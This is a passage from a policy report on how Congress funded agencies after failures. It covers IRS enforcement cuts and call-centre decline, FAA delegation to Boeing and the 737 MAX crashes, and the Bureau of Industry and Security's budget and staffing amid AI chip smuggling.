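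The House did more than punish the IRS. Its bill for 2014 would have held back 10% of the agency's enforcement money until it carried out all nine of the inspector general's recommendations. Unlike the House's demands on the SEC, this was a condition the agency could meet, although the IRS had accepted only seven of the recommendations. The bill would also have given the inspector general $5.5 million more than the president had requested.

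The inspector general had asked for clearer guidance on measuring a group's primary activity, and the IRS later proposed a regulation on the political activities of social welfare groups. Republicans feared that it would limit free speech, and the 2016 budget law barred the IRS from spending money on it. Whatever the regulation's faults, the ban left in place the vague standard that had confused the Cincinnati staff.

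### What the IRS could no longer do

Between 2010 and 2018, the IRS's appropriation fell by 20% after inflation, and its workforce fell by 22%. Enforcement lost 31% of its staff, or about 15,000 people. According to CBO, the number of revenue agents, who handle the most complex audits, fell by 35%, and the number of revenue officers, who collect difficult debts, fell by 48%. Meanwhile, the number of tax returns rose by 5%.

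Audits fell with the staff. The figures for 2019 come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Internal Revenue Service's Enforcement Budget and Tax Compliance*.

| Share of returns audited | 2010 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Individuals with incomes of $1 million or more | 8.4% | about 3% | 2.4% |
| Corporations with assets of $20 billion or more | 98% | about 50% | 49.9% |

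In 2013 Rogers argued that the IRS needed no more money because it was about to collect more tax than ever before. But revenue grows with the economy, and taxpayers pay most of what they owe without an audit. The additional tax that auditors recommended fell from $46 billion in 2010 to $23 billion in 2018. The CBO estimated that spending another $20 billion on enforcement over ten years would bring in $61 billion. On that estimate, cutting enforcement increases the deficit, so saving money is a poor explanation for the cuts.

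### "Start answering the phone"

In 2010, 74% of callers who wanted to speak to a person at the IRS reached one. The share was 64% in 2014 and fell to 38% in 2015, according to GAO's *2015 Tax Filing Season* (2015). Those who got through waited more than 30 minutes on average, almost three times as long as in 2010.

Since 2010, the number of people wanting to talk to IRS staff had fallen by 6%, but the IRS had 34% fewer staff on the phones, and they answered only half as many calls. Each call also took about two minutes longer, partly because more callers asked about identity theft or the health law. Officials told GAO that callers could spend up to 15 seconds of a call talking about the long waits and dropped connections.

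Republicans blamed the IRS. In April 2015 the House Ways and Means Committee's *IRS Diverts Funding Away from Customer Service, Says New Report* accused the agency of having "deliberately cut funding for customer service". Congress had kept the appropriation for taxpayer services level that year. The IRS can spend the fees it charges for some services as it likes, and it had cut the amount of fee money going to taxpayer services from $183 million to $45 million. It put most of the fees into computer systems, many of them for the health law.

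The committee had a point about 2015. The shift of $138 million was larger than that year's fall in money for taxpayer services. The IRS had also cut overtime and, fearing a backlog of more than a year, moved staff from the phones to letters. It had forecast the 38% itself. GAO's *Internal Revenue Service* (2015) had already said that more money was "not the only solution".

But Congress had created most of the pressure. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Poor IRS Service Reflects Congress's Deep Funding Cuts* pointed out that since 2010 Congress had cut funding for taxpayer services by more than twice the amount the IRS shifted elsewhere. Congress also provided no new money for computer systems that the health law required, though the IRS had asked for over $300 million. The center generally favors more public spending, but IRS managers gave the same explanation in a later inspector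 general's audit, reproduced by Tax Notes.

In June 2015 Crenshaw presented a bill that would cut the IRS by another $838 million. In the House Appropriations Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2015), he said that the IRS and the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, bore the brunt of the cuts because of their "recent history of inappropriate behavior". He added that the committee expected the IRS "to stop making excuses and to start answering the phone". Rogers called the cuts to underperforming agencies "commensurate with their actions", according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers Slash IRS Budget as Punishment for 'Underperforming'* (2015). On the same day the inspector general reported that smaller budgets had worsened service and reduced the money collected.

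This proposal comes close to completing the loop. Crenshaw would have given taxpayer services $75 million more, so the cut was not aimed at the phones, but he would have taken $538 million from enforcement and $338 million from operations support, which pays for most of the agency's computing. The IRS had moved fee revenue away from the phones because operations support was short of money, and a deeper cut there would have given it reason to do so again.

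Congress did not pass that cut. Senate Republicans, who were now in the majority, had proposed a smaller cut of $470 million. Then a budget deal in November 2015 raised spending limits, and Congress gave the IRS an extra $290 million for customer service, fraud detection and computer security (House Appropriations Committee's *FY 2016 Omnibus* (2015)). The rest of its budget stayed flat. Nina Olson, the National Taxpayer Advocate, whose office represents taxpayers within the IRS, said the money had helped. The share of calls answered rose to 79% in 2017, according to The Washington Times (2017), although only 40% of callers who wanted to arrange a payment got through.

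Congress therefore responded to the second failure with more money, even though the House committee was still citing "a history of inappropriate behavior" in its bill for 2017 (House Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations Committee Releases Fiscal Year 2017 Financial Services Bill*). Enforcement funding did not recover in the same way. For 2018 Congress raised funding for taxpayer services from $2.16 billion to $2.51 billion but left enforcement at $4.86 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2018). One likely reason is that people complain to their representatives when they cannot get through to the IRS, but not when the IRS fails to carry out an audit. If so, an agency whose failures directly annoy voters is better protected from the loop of failures and budget cuts than one that prevents hidden harm.

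### The $80 billion that Congress took back

In 2022 Democrats tried to protect IRS funding from yearly budget fights. The Inflation Reduction Act gave the agency about $80 billion to spend over roughly ten years, on top of its yearly appropriations. More than half was for enforcement, Janet Holtzblatt of the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center told Leddy in *After Further Cuts, Experts Discuss the Future of IRS Enforcement*.

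Congress took back about $53 billion, or two-thirds of the original sum, in four steps. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of June 2023 removed about $1.4 billion. The appropriations law of March 2024 removed $20.2 billion, and the continuing resolution of March 2025 removed the same amount again. A law that President Trump signed on February 3, 2026 removed another $11.7 billion, according to MGO's *Legislative Roundup*.

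Republicans began to take back the Inflation Reduction Act's IRS funding after winning the House in November 2022, though no new scandal had prompted them. No Republican in Congress had voted for the act earlier that year. The first two cuts became law while Democrats still held the Senate and the presidency, as part of wider deals on the debt limit and the annual budget. A large unspent balance is easy to give up in such a deal because taking it back causes no immediate layoffs and frees money for other programs.

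The multi-year money still gave the IRS some protection. Its opponents had to pass a law to remove the funds, whereas they can block an increase in an annual appropriation by not agreeing to it. This gave the agency time, and no later Congress could recover what it had already spent. A government AI body with multi-year funding would have the same limited protection and reason to spend early. But hiring quickly has its own drawbacks, as the SEC found after Enron.

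The act did not protect the annual budget either. The February 2026 law set the IRS's appropriation at $11.2 billion, $900 million less than in 2010 even before adjusting for inflation.

The money also could not keep staff whom the president wanted to leave, because multi-year funding restrains only the legislature. In the first half of 2025 the IRS lost about a quarter of its employees, many of whom accepted the same kind of resignation offer as SEC staff. The departures roughly undid the hiring since 2022, while billions from the act were still unspent.

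The effects of the losses have also become harder to measure. The Treasury's internal watchdog lost nearly a third of its staff, according to a report by House Democrats described in Bloomberg Tax's *DOGE 'Starved' Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). In early 2026 the IRS decided to judge its call centers by how fast they answer and how many callers hang up (Zaretsky, in *IRS Leadership Changes and Funding Fights, State Budgets*), which will make their performance hard to compare with the 38% of 2015.

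## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) two main jobs are running US air traffic control and regulating safety, which it does by approving aircraft designs, overseeing factories and inspecting airlines. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed serious failures in how the FAA had approved the design. Congress passed a reform law and told the FAA to strengthen its oversight, but did not punish the agency as it had punished the IRS. The largest sums of money, however, came later, after a different kind of accident, and went to air traffic control.

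### How the FAA approves an aircraft

Before a manufacturer can sell a new aircraft model in the United States, the FAA must approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA also approves production, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. To get the type certificate, the manufacturer runs tests and writes analyses to show that the design meets the FAA's standards. Someone then has to "find" compliance, which means officially confirming that the evidence is good enough.

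Delegation lets the manufacturer's own employees make many of these findings for the FAA. A Boeing engineer with this authority, called a designee, might review a test and confirm that a part meets the standard. The FAA remains responsible for the result, so it should have its own engineers assess new and safety-critical features and check the designees' work where the risk is high. Aviation authorities around the world delegate this way because manufacturers know their products best, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

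Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual engineers as designees, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it began authorizing whole companies instead, and experienced companies could choose and manage their own designees. Boeing had about 1,500, and its managers and advisers stood between them and the FAA's experts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that designees used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, a check the engineer believed no longer existed.

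Boeing applied for an amended type certificate for the MAX, which allowed it to be approved as a change to the 737, an aircraft the FAA had first approved in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, only the altered parts of a design and the areas they affect need a new assessment. In 2019 the FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the MAX's flight controls. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that the FAA had followed the rule, but that the rule did not adequately cover how many small changes add up or how pilots cope with them.

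Experts interviewed by a special committee of the Transportation Department said that a completely new certificate for the MAX would not have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told senators that this was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing leave out modern safety features such as newer systems for alerting the crew.

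### Why delegation grew

By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, partly because the FAA was short of staff. The 2005 program was partly meant to reduce the number of questions that reached the FAA's technical experts. According to GAO, union representatives said in 2015 that the FAA already had too few inspectors and engineers to oversee its designees. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG) found the same year that the FAA had no comprehensive way to determine how many people it needed. FAA inspectors often reported paperwork errors rather than problems that could bring down an aircraft.

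Industry also pressed for more delegation, and Congress helped by passing a 2012 law that required the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by Ali Bahrami, who managed the agency's office for large aircraft, and a Boeing employee. The committee's advice led the FAA to expand delegation. In 2019 Bahrami, by then the FAA's head of aviation safety, commissioned the joint review of the MAX.

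The FAA also planned a reorganization that would make approvals faster and more predictable. Three unions objected in February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX. They said the plan would reduce engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%, and that expecting a company under financial pressure to always make the right finding "contradicts human nature". Their warning about financial pressure also applied to the existing system. But the reorganization cannot explain how the MAX was certified, because the FAA carried it out afterward, in July 2017. Nor can a 2018 law that created an FAA office to manage delegation.

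Delegation grew mostly while flying was very safe, whereas the claimed loop starts with a publicized failure. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. The House committee's staff thought this safety record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

One clear warning came in January 2013, when batteries caught fire on Boeing's new 787 and the fleet was grounded for three and a half months. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, later found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not caught the omission.

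In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and the number it kept had fallen from 59 to 12. The tasks vary in size, so the drop does not measure how much less work the FAA did. Still, the agency handed over far more of this project after a public failure of certification, and it did not need a vote in Congress to do so.

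### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, but later extended it to lower speeds and made it much more aggressive. A single faulty sensor could set it off. In both crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

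The FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes. Boeing did not include MCAS among them, so the FAA did not focus on it, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The House committee found a record of a 2013 Boeing meeting at which employees worried that calling MCAS new could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing designee approved the decision. Boeing told the committee that the employees had only agreed to keep the name MCAS. But according to the same record, Boeing would use that name internally and the other description externally.

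The FAA's test pilots learned in the summer of 2016 that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its importance. The joint review found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the change. The FAA had originally kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own engineers, but later delegated those to Boeing too.

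Boeing's designees knew other things that they did not pass on:

- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". This should have made Boeing question its assumptions about how fast pilots react. Several designees knew about the test between 2015 and 2018.
- In 2016 a designee asked whether MCAS could activate again and again, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft. Boeing made small adjustments but decided there was "No real requirement violation".
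- In 2017 a designee knew that a warning light did not work on most of the MAX fleet. The light should have told pilots when the aircraft's sensors disagreed. Boeing continued to deliver aircraft with the fault.

The designees had no specific duty to report safety concerns to the FAA, so they broke no reporting rule when they didn't tell the agency about the simulator test. Extra FAA staff checking for broken rules might not have noticed anything.

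Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of the software, and many pilots did not know it existed.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency order telling pilots how to respond if the aircraft's tail controls moved without their input. According to Gates, FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the crash, and the FAA began asking Boeing detailed questions in January 2019. Its staff drafted a report concluding that nobody could have worked out from Boeing's safety assessment exactly how MCAS functioned. Managers were still reviewing the draft when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, killing 157. They never finished it, because they considered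 it "overtaken by events".

### Staffing, expertise and pressure

The FAA office in Seattle that oversaw Boeing had 45 employees, according to the joint review. Only 24 were engineers, and six of those were senior. The office had one engineer for about every 62 Boeing designees and two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programs. The staff had to approve the work that the FAA had kept and supervise everything it had delegated.

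The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that a lack of resources "may have contributed" to the FAA having too few specialists on the MAX. Some of the office's engineers had little experience with key technical features. The FAA also employed very few experts in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines. This was a serious gap because Boeing was counting on pilots to recognize an MCAS fault and react quickly. The reviewers still thought that even extensive delegation need not make flying less safe if the regulator stays closely involved.

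The House committee's staff were more certain. They wrote that the FAA delegated extensively because it had too few employees, and that its specialists would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. Democratic staff wrote the report without the Republicans, and nobody can test its claim about what the specialists would have done. But the findings of the joint review, whose members had no stake in American party politics, lend the report some support.

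A shortage of capacity explains the FAA's failure with MCAS better than it explains the SEC's failure with Madoff. SEC staff examined Madoff's business repeatedly but failed to make a simple check, whereas the FAA had given the crucial documents to Boeing and had few people left to read them. By this report's test, an independent inquiry traced the FAA's failure partly to missing capacity. There is much less evidence that Congress caused the shortage to punish an earlier failure.

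Adding engineers need not have been expensive. At $200,000 per engineer per year, the figure used for the invented agency above, doubling the Boeing office's 24 engineers would have cost about $5 million a year. By comparison, the FAA had agreed to a $12 million penalty from Boeing in 2015 for a series of other safety problems. It would have been harder to find another 24 engineers who understood modern flight controls and would accept a government salary.

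Hiring more engineers would also have done little good if their managers overruled them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that senior FAA managers had sometimes rejected their own experts' safety advice and sided with Boeing, including over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's protection against lightning. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure, such as from industry, interfered with safety decisions. One employee said meetings with Boeing felt like going to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In the same survey, 52% of respondents said that their organization had too few people and resources for safety, so the survey is evidence of both outside pressure and a lack of resources. However, only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff answered, and unhappy employees may have been more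 likely to reply.

Designees were also under pressure. In Boeing's 2016 survey of them, 39% of those who answered perceived possible "undue pressure" and 29% feared consequences if they reported it. The 2015 settlement had already required Boeing's two most senior people in the delegation program to stop advocating for the company. In 2019 The Washington Post reported that Boeing had not met all its obligations under the settlement. The FAA could have demanded up to $24 million more but had not, which suggests it was unwilling to act rather than short of staff.

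DOT OIG reached a similarly mixed conclusion in February 2021. It found that engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to combine certification with oversight, and that Boeing's delegation program did not give designees enough independence. Gates reports that DOT OIG also criticized the office's culture of putting certification schedules first.

### The reform law of 2020 and the door-plug accident

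The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to strengthen its oversight and set up an expert panel on delegation. The act authorized $27 million a year for 2021 to 2023 to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors, human-factors specialists and software experts, whose skills the FAA had lacked. This was a modest sum, enough to pay for 135 people at $200,000 each.

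Staff numbers are a better measure of what changed than the amount of money authorized. The FAA's aviation safety organization had 7,147 members at the time of the culture survey and 7,477 in January 2026. If the two counts cover the same jobs, its workforce grew by less than 5% in about six years. Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021) reported soon after the act that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources. Staff numbers are also a poor measure of skills. GAO found that the FAA did not regularly review its whole training program for inspectors and engineers, so it could not tell whether the training had gaps, such as in new technologies.

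The other reforms went slowly. The FAA accepted all 14 of DOT OIG's recommendations in 2021, but it set target dates almost five years away for many of them because it wanted to agree on changes with foreign authorities. Two were still open in June 2026, including one to update the Changed Product Rule, under which the FAA had certified the MAX. The FAA expert panel later made 53 recommendations of its own. Boeing designees had told the panel that they doubted whether the company's reporting systems would protect people who raised concerns.

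In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The accident resulted from how Boeing had assembled the aircraft, so it involved the FAA's oversight of factories rather than its approval of designs. The 2020 law had concentrated on certification, the part of the system that had just failed. But Congress had also received warnings about production before the accident. The House committee's 2020 report devoted a chapter to production pressure, and whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee about "relentless" schedule pressure on the people building the MAX.

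DOT OIG investigated the FAA's processes for finding and fixing problems in Boeing's factories at the request of both parties' leaders on the House transportation committee. *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that those processes were "not effective". Congress passed a broad law on the FAA's programs in May 2024, but the House had passed its version the year before the accident, so the law was not simply a response to it. One of its provisions ordered an audit of the FAA's plans for its safety workforce.

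Since then, the FAA has been giving work back to Boeing. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, it restored the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). This could be the later, declining part of Coffee's curve, in which regulators relax as public attention fades. It could equally mean that Boeing's factories have improved and inspectors can now spend their time on bigger risks. DOT OIG has opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026), and its findings may help settle the question.

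### Billions for air traffic control

In January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Within weeks, the Trump administration laid off some FAA employees. PBS News' *How DOGE’s cutbacks at the FAA could affect aviation safety* (2025) examined these layoffs. They were part of a drive to shrink the federal workforce that affected nearly every agency, so they were not a punishment for the crash.

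In 2025, Congress provided $12.5 billion to upgrade air traffic control, more than 150 times the total that the 2020 act had authorized for certification experts. Radar and telecommunications cost more than engineers' salaries, so the difference does not show how much Congress cared about each problem. But most of the new money went to equipment for running the airspace, which could not correct weaknesses in how the FAA approves aircraft or oversees factories.

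By September 2026 the administration wanted another $30 billion, which would bring the program to $42.5 billion, according to *US Seeks $30 Billion More For Air Traffic Control Overhaul* (Comoglio, 2026). In November a failure led the FAA to stop takeoffs nationwide, and within days officials raised the new request to $50 billion. They told Congress that $10 billion was urgent, mainly for technology and telecommunications, and that the other $40 billion would replace more than 200 aging towers and other facilities over several years.

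*Duffy and Bedford’s $50B FAA Request Faces Congress’ Scrutiny* (Daleo, 2026) reports that members of both parties objected to the request, calling it rushed and asking for a detailed plan. The FAA had spent only $4.5 billion of the $12.5 billion, and GAO had found that the agency had no single schedule for the whole program. The SEC had a similar problem after Enron, when it could not use all of its larger budget. The comparison is a little harsh, because control towers take more than a few months to build. Even so, the FAA's failures had led to offers of money faster than the agency could spend it.

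New equipment does not fill empty posts either. In April 2025, the smaller control towers that contractors run for the FAA were short 276 controllers, or about 18%, according to *FAA Improves Monitoring, but ATC Tower Staffing Lags* (Wilder, 2026).

The 43-day government shutdown of October and November 2025 caused a more sudden shortage. Controllers had to work without pay, and as more of them stayed away, the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports. Passengers noticed at once. Missed inspections are much harder to see, and airlines don't cancel flights when the FAA has too few engineers to read safety assessments.

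### Fewer inspectors in 2025 and 2026

While Congress was paying for new equipment, the FAA was losing safety inspectors. In fiscal year 2025 it hired 338 and lost 424, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* (2026). The FAA's latest plan aims to reverse the decline.

| | Current staff | Planned hires in fiscal 2026 | Target for 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inspectors | 4,086 | 351 | 4,888 |
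| Safety engineers | 728 | 90 | 810 |

The shortage already affects inspections. Mitch Behm, the Transportation Department's deputy inspector general, told House appropriators in March 2026 that the FAA was struggling to complete all its required inspections. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026) reports that inspectors sometimes used video for inspections that would normally need a visit. A month earlier, DOT OIG had found that the FAA had too few inspectors and too small a travel budget to oversee the safety risks in United Airlines' maintenance, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026).

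These findings about capacity come from outside the FAA, so the agency did not write them to support a budget request. They do not show that Congress withheld money because of the MAX or the door plug. Some of the inspectors may have retired, and others may have left because of the administration's wider effort to reduce staff.

The FAA does not have complete information on its safety workforce. It employs 44,979 people and publishes two workforce plans covering 19,862 of them, mainly controllers, inspectors and engineers. Another 10,808 are in neither plan, even though the FAA considers their jobs critical to its mission or to public safety, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (2026), a blog's account of a DOT OIG audit. These employees include airport safety inspectors and the managers who supervise controllers. FAA officials told the auditors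 that the agency completes only the workforce plans the law requires.

The FAA also changed its job categories in 2025 to decide who could join the government's resignation program, used the new categories in that year's safety workforce plan, and returned to the old ones for 2026. It uses separate categories to decide whom to send home during a shutdown. Bureaucracy Times makes fun of all this, but when categories change every year, Congress cannot easily tell whether the employees it paid for are still there.

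The FAA plans to hire 351 inspectors in fiscal 2026, but if as many leave as in 2025, it will still end the year with 73 fewer. It needs to gain about 90 a year to reach its target for 2035.

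## Export enforcement and the smuggling of AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the Commerce Department, decides which sensitive goods American companies may sell abroad and investigates people who break the rules. The goods include advanced chips for training and running AI models. The United States has restricted China's access to the best of these chips since October 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the limits. Congress responded by giving BIS more money, the opposite of what the loop predicts. Yet by early 2026 the agency had lost about a fifth of its staff, and its license decisions were taking much longer.

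### Licenses, agents and visits

BIS controls "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that wants to export a restricted item applies for a license. Engineers and analysts in BIS's Export Administration unit assess the item, the buyer and the stated purpose, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application. BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies that American firms may not supply without special permission.

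A license depends heavily on what the buyer says. A company in Southeast Asia could order servers containing AI chips, declare that it will use them itself, and then send them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can check the buyer before approving the sale. After delivery, it can also send an export control officer to check that the goods are still there and being used properly. If the officer finds a problem or cannot get in, analysts in the United States should put the buyer on a watch list or refer the case to BIS's special agents. According to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, the agency had about 150 criminal investigators and only 12 export control officers abroad, in ten cities.

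A ban on selling chips to China achieves little if nobody checks where the chips go after they reach a permitted country. But China's supply also depends on which sales the US allows. The Trump administration has agreed to let some advanced chips go to China, though not Nvidia's best, so China's supply could grow even without smuggling.

### A budget that doubled

BIS's funding rose from about $94 million to $191 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. The number of posts that Congress funded rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Consumer prices rose by roughly 35% over the same years, so the budget grew by about half in real terms, close to the 45% growth in posts.

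About $58 million of the increase, or 60%, came in 2022 and 2023. BIS spent it mainly on export controls against Russia after it invaded Ukraine, and on a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains from foreign adversaries. GAO does not name the chip controls on China among the main uses, although agents who joined to work on Russia can also investigate Chinese cases.

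The number of licenses grew much less than the budget in the later part of this period. BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in July 2026, Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, gave figures that imply about the same yearly average for 2019 to 2023. The extra work came from new rules and from buyers who were better at hiding. David Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement unit, told a House subcommittee that violators use increasingly complex international networks to disguise what they are doing (Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*).

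BIS's agents had an average of 23 cases each according to one part of the agency's 2026 budget request, and 26 according to another. Agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations usually had six to ten.

Nobody can say with confidence how many people BIS needs. It last made a plan for its whole workforce in 2016. GAO recommended a new long-term plan in 2025, and the Commerce Department agreed. But that December it told GAO it did not intend to respond further to the recommendations. BIS has since asked Congress for the largest budgets in its history.

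### Unfinished checks and smuggled servers

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) reports that American companies made about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and that BIS selected 642 of them for a visit to the buyer after delivery. That is about one in 14,600, but the ratio understates the coverage because most exports are ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect.

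The auditors were more concerned about the 642, of which 99 were still open in BIS's case system, some after several years. In 23 of these cases, covering goods worth $1.75 million, no visit had taken place. In most of the other 76, BIS staff had made the visit but not closed the case on time. Because of the delays, analysts had failed to put Chinese parties on the watch list after an unsatisfactory result in 13 cases, and had not opened a preliminary investigation in five.

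BIS's managers learned about the backlog from the auditors. The inspector general blamed weak supervision, and had reported similar problems in May with checks related to Russia and Belarus. One BIS supervisor partly blamed the case system, which cannot flag overdue checks, so officials have to look through the records one at a time. Poor software is also a capacity problem, but BIS would not need hundreds of new agents to keep track of 642 visits over five years.

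More money may have helped BIS make more visits. In 2022, it selected 62 exports to China and Hong Kong for a visit. After Congress increased the agency's budget, it selected 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024. The budget may not fully explain the change, because the number also depends on whether buyers let the officers in.

The sums in the smuggling cases are far larger than those in the audit. In February 2026 Peters described recent indictments and arrests in Texas and Florida for smuggling advanced AI chips. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that three people had been indicted over a "multi-billion dollar" scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). BIS also settled with Applied Materials for $252 million in February, after the company illegally exported chipmaking equipment to a firm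 on the Entity List.

Neither official gave a number of chips. Warren's letter quotes a press report that China may have obtained thousands of high-end chips because of an oversight, which suggests a gap in the rules more than smuggling. The growing number of cases is hard to interpret without a good estimate of how many chips are smuggled in total. An indictment shows that smugglers evaded the controls for a while and that investigators eventually caught them. More indictments could therefore mean more smuggling, better enforcement or both.

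### More money from Congress

To justify a larger budget for 2026, BIS told Congress that adversaries were illegally obtaining advanced chips, including for use by China's military. It asked for $303 million, 59% more than the $191 million it received in both 2024 and 2025. The money would have paid for 245 more posts, including 193 special agents.

Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that the House committee's bill gave BIS the full amount. But the Senate committee approved only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The compromise gave BIS $235 million. It passed in January 2026 with large majorities in both parties, by 397 votes to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

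BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 posts for 2027. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, lists 290 enforcement agents, 40 officers abroad and 38 engineers among the additions.

| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414 million (draft) | undecided |

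In *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the House Appropriations Committee presented the increase as a way to protect American technology and counter China. The same bill would cut the Commerce Department as a whole by 8.8% and its International Trade Administration by a quarter, so the increase was not part of a general rise in the department's funding.

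Hal Rogers, who championed the IRS cuts, now chairs the subcommittee that funds BIS, and the subcommittee's bill would nearly double the agency's budget. Rogers evidently does not follow a general rule of giving less money to agencies with problems. One likely reason for the difference is that legislators who want to keep American technology from China see smuggling as a reason to hire more agents, whereas many Republicans had wanted a smaller IRS before its scandal.

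BIS has not yet received the money. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May 2026 by 32 votes to 28. Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its version on November 12, but as a draft that the committee had yet to consider. In early December, BIS is still funded by the government-wide stopgap. Trapnell reports that the White House has suggested extending the stopgap to March 31. The White House has also requested extra money in the extension, including for missile defense and firefighting, but BIS is not among the requests named.

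If Congress extends the stopgap to March 31 without an exception for BIS, the agency will not be able to start spending the increase until half the fiscal year has passed. It will then have six months to spend a full year's money, and might not spend it all. The Senate committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), would reduce this risk a little by letting BIS keep $94 million of its funding until it is spent.

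### Fewer people on a bigger budget

BIS's workforce shrank while its budget was growing. The government's personnel office recorded a loss of 101 BIS employees, or 19%, since 2024. That figure appears in the fullest account, Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation. Much of the article's other detail comes from more than 20 anonymous sources.

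| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $191 million (2024) | $235 million (2026) |
| Employees | about 530 (2024) | about 430 (early 2026) |
| Applications processed | nearly 38,000 (fiscal 2023) | 30,500 (2025) |
| Average time per license | 38 days (2023) | 62 days (2025) |
| New Entity List entries | 465 (2023) | none from October 10, 2025 to late July 2026 |

Warren's letter also mentions a loss of "roughly 20%", but that figure is for the whole Commerce Department. It comes from GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), a June study of how the Trump administration's orders had affected staffing at agencies that protect health and safety. According to Legis1's summary, GAO examined Commerce's weather and ocean agency more closely, not BIS. The two percentages are close by coincidence, and only the personnel office's figure is evidence about BIS.

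About four-fifths of BIS's budget increase went to enforcement, where the budget rose from $86 million in 2024 to $122 million in 2026. Meanwhile, by Bloomberg's count, nearly a fifth of the 218 people in Export Administration, the unit that processes licenses, had left. They included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts had changed hands since the start of 2025.

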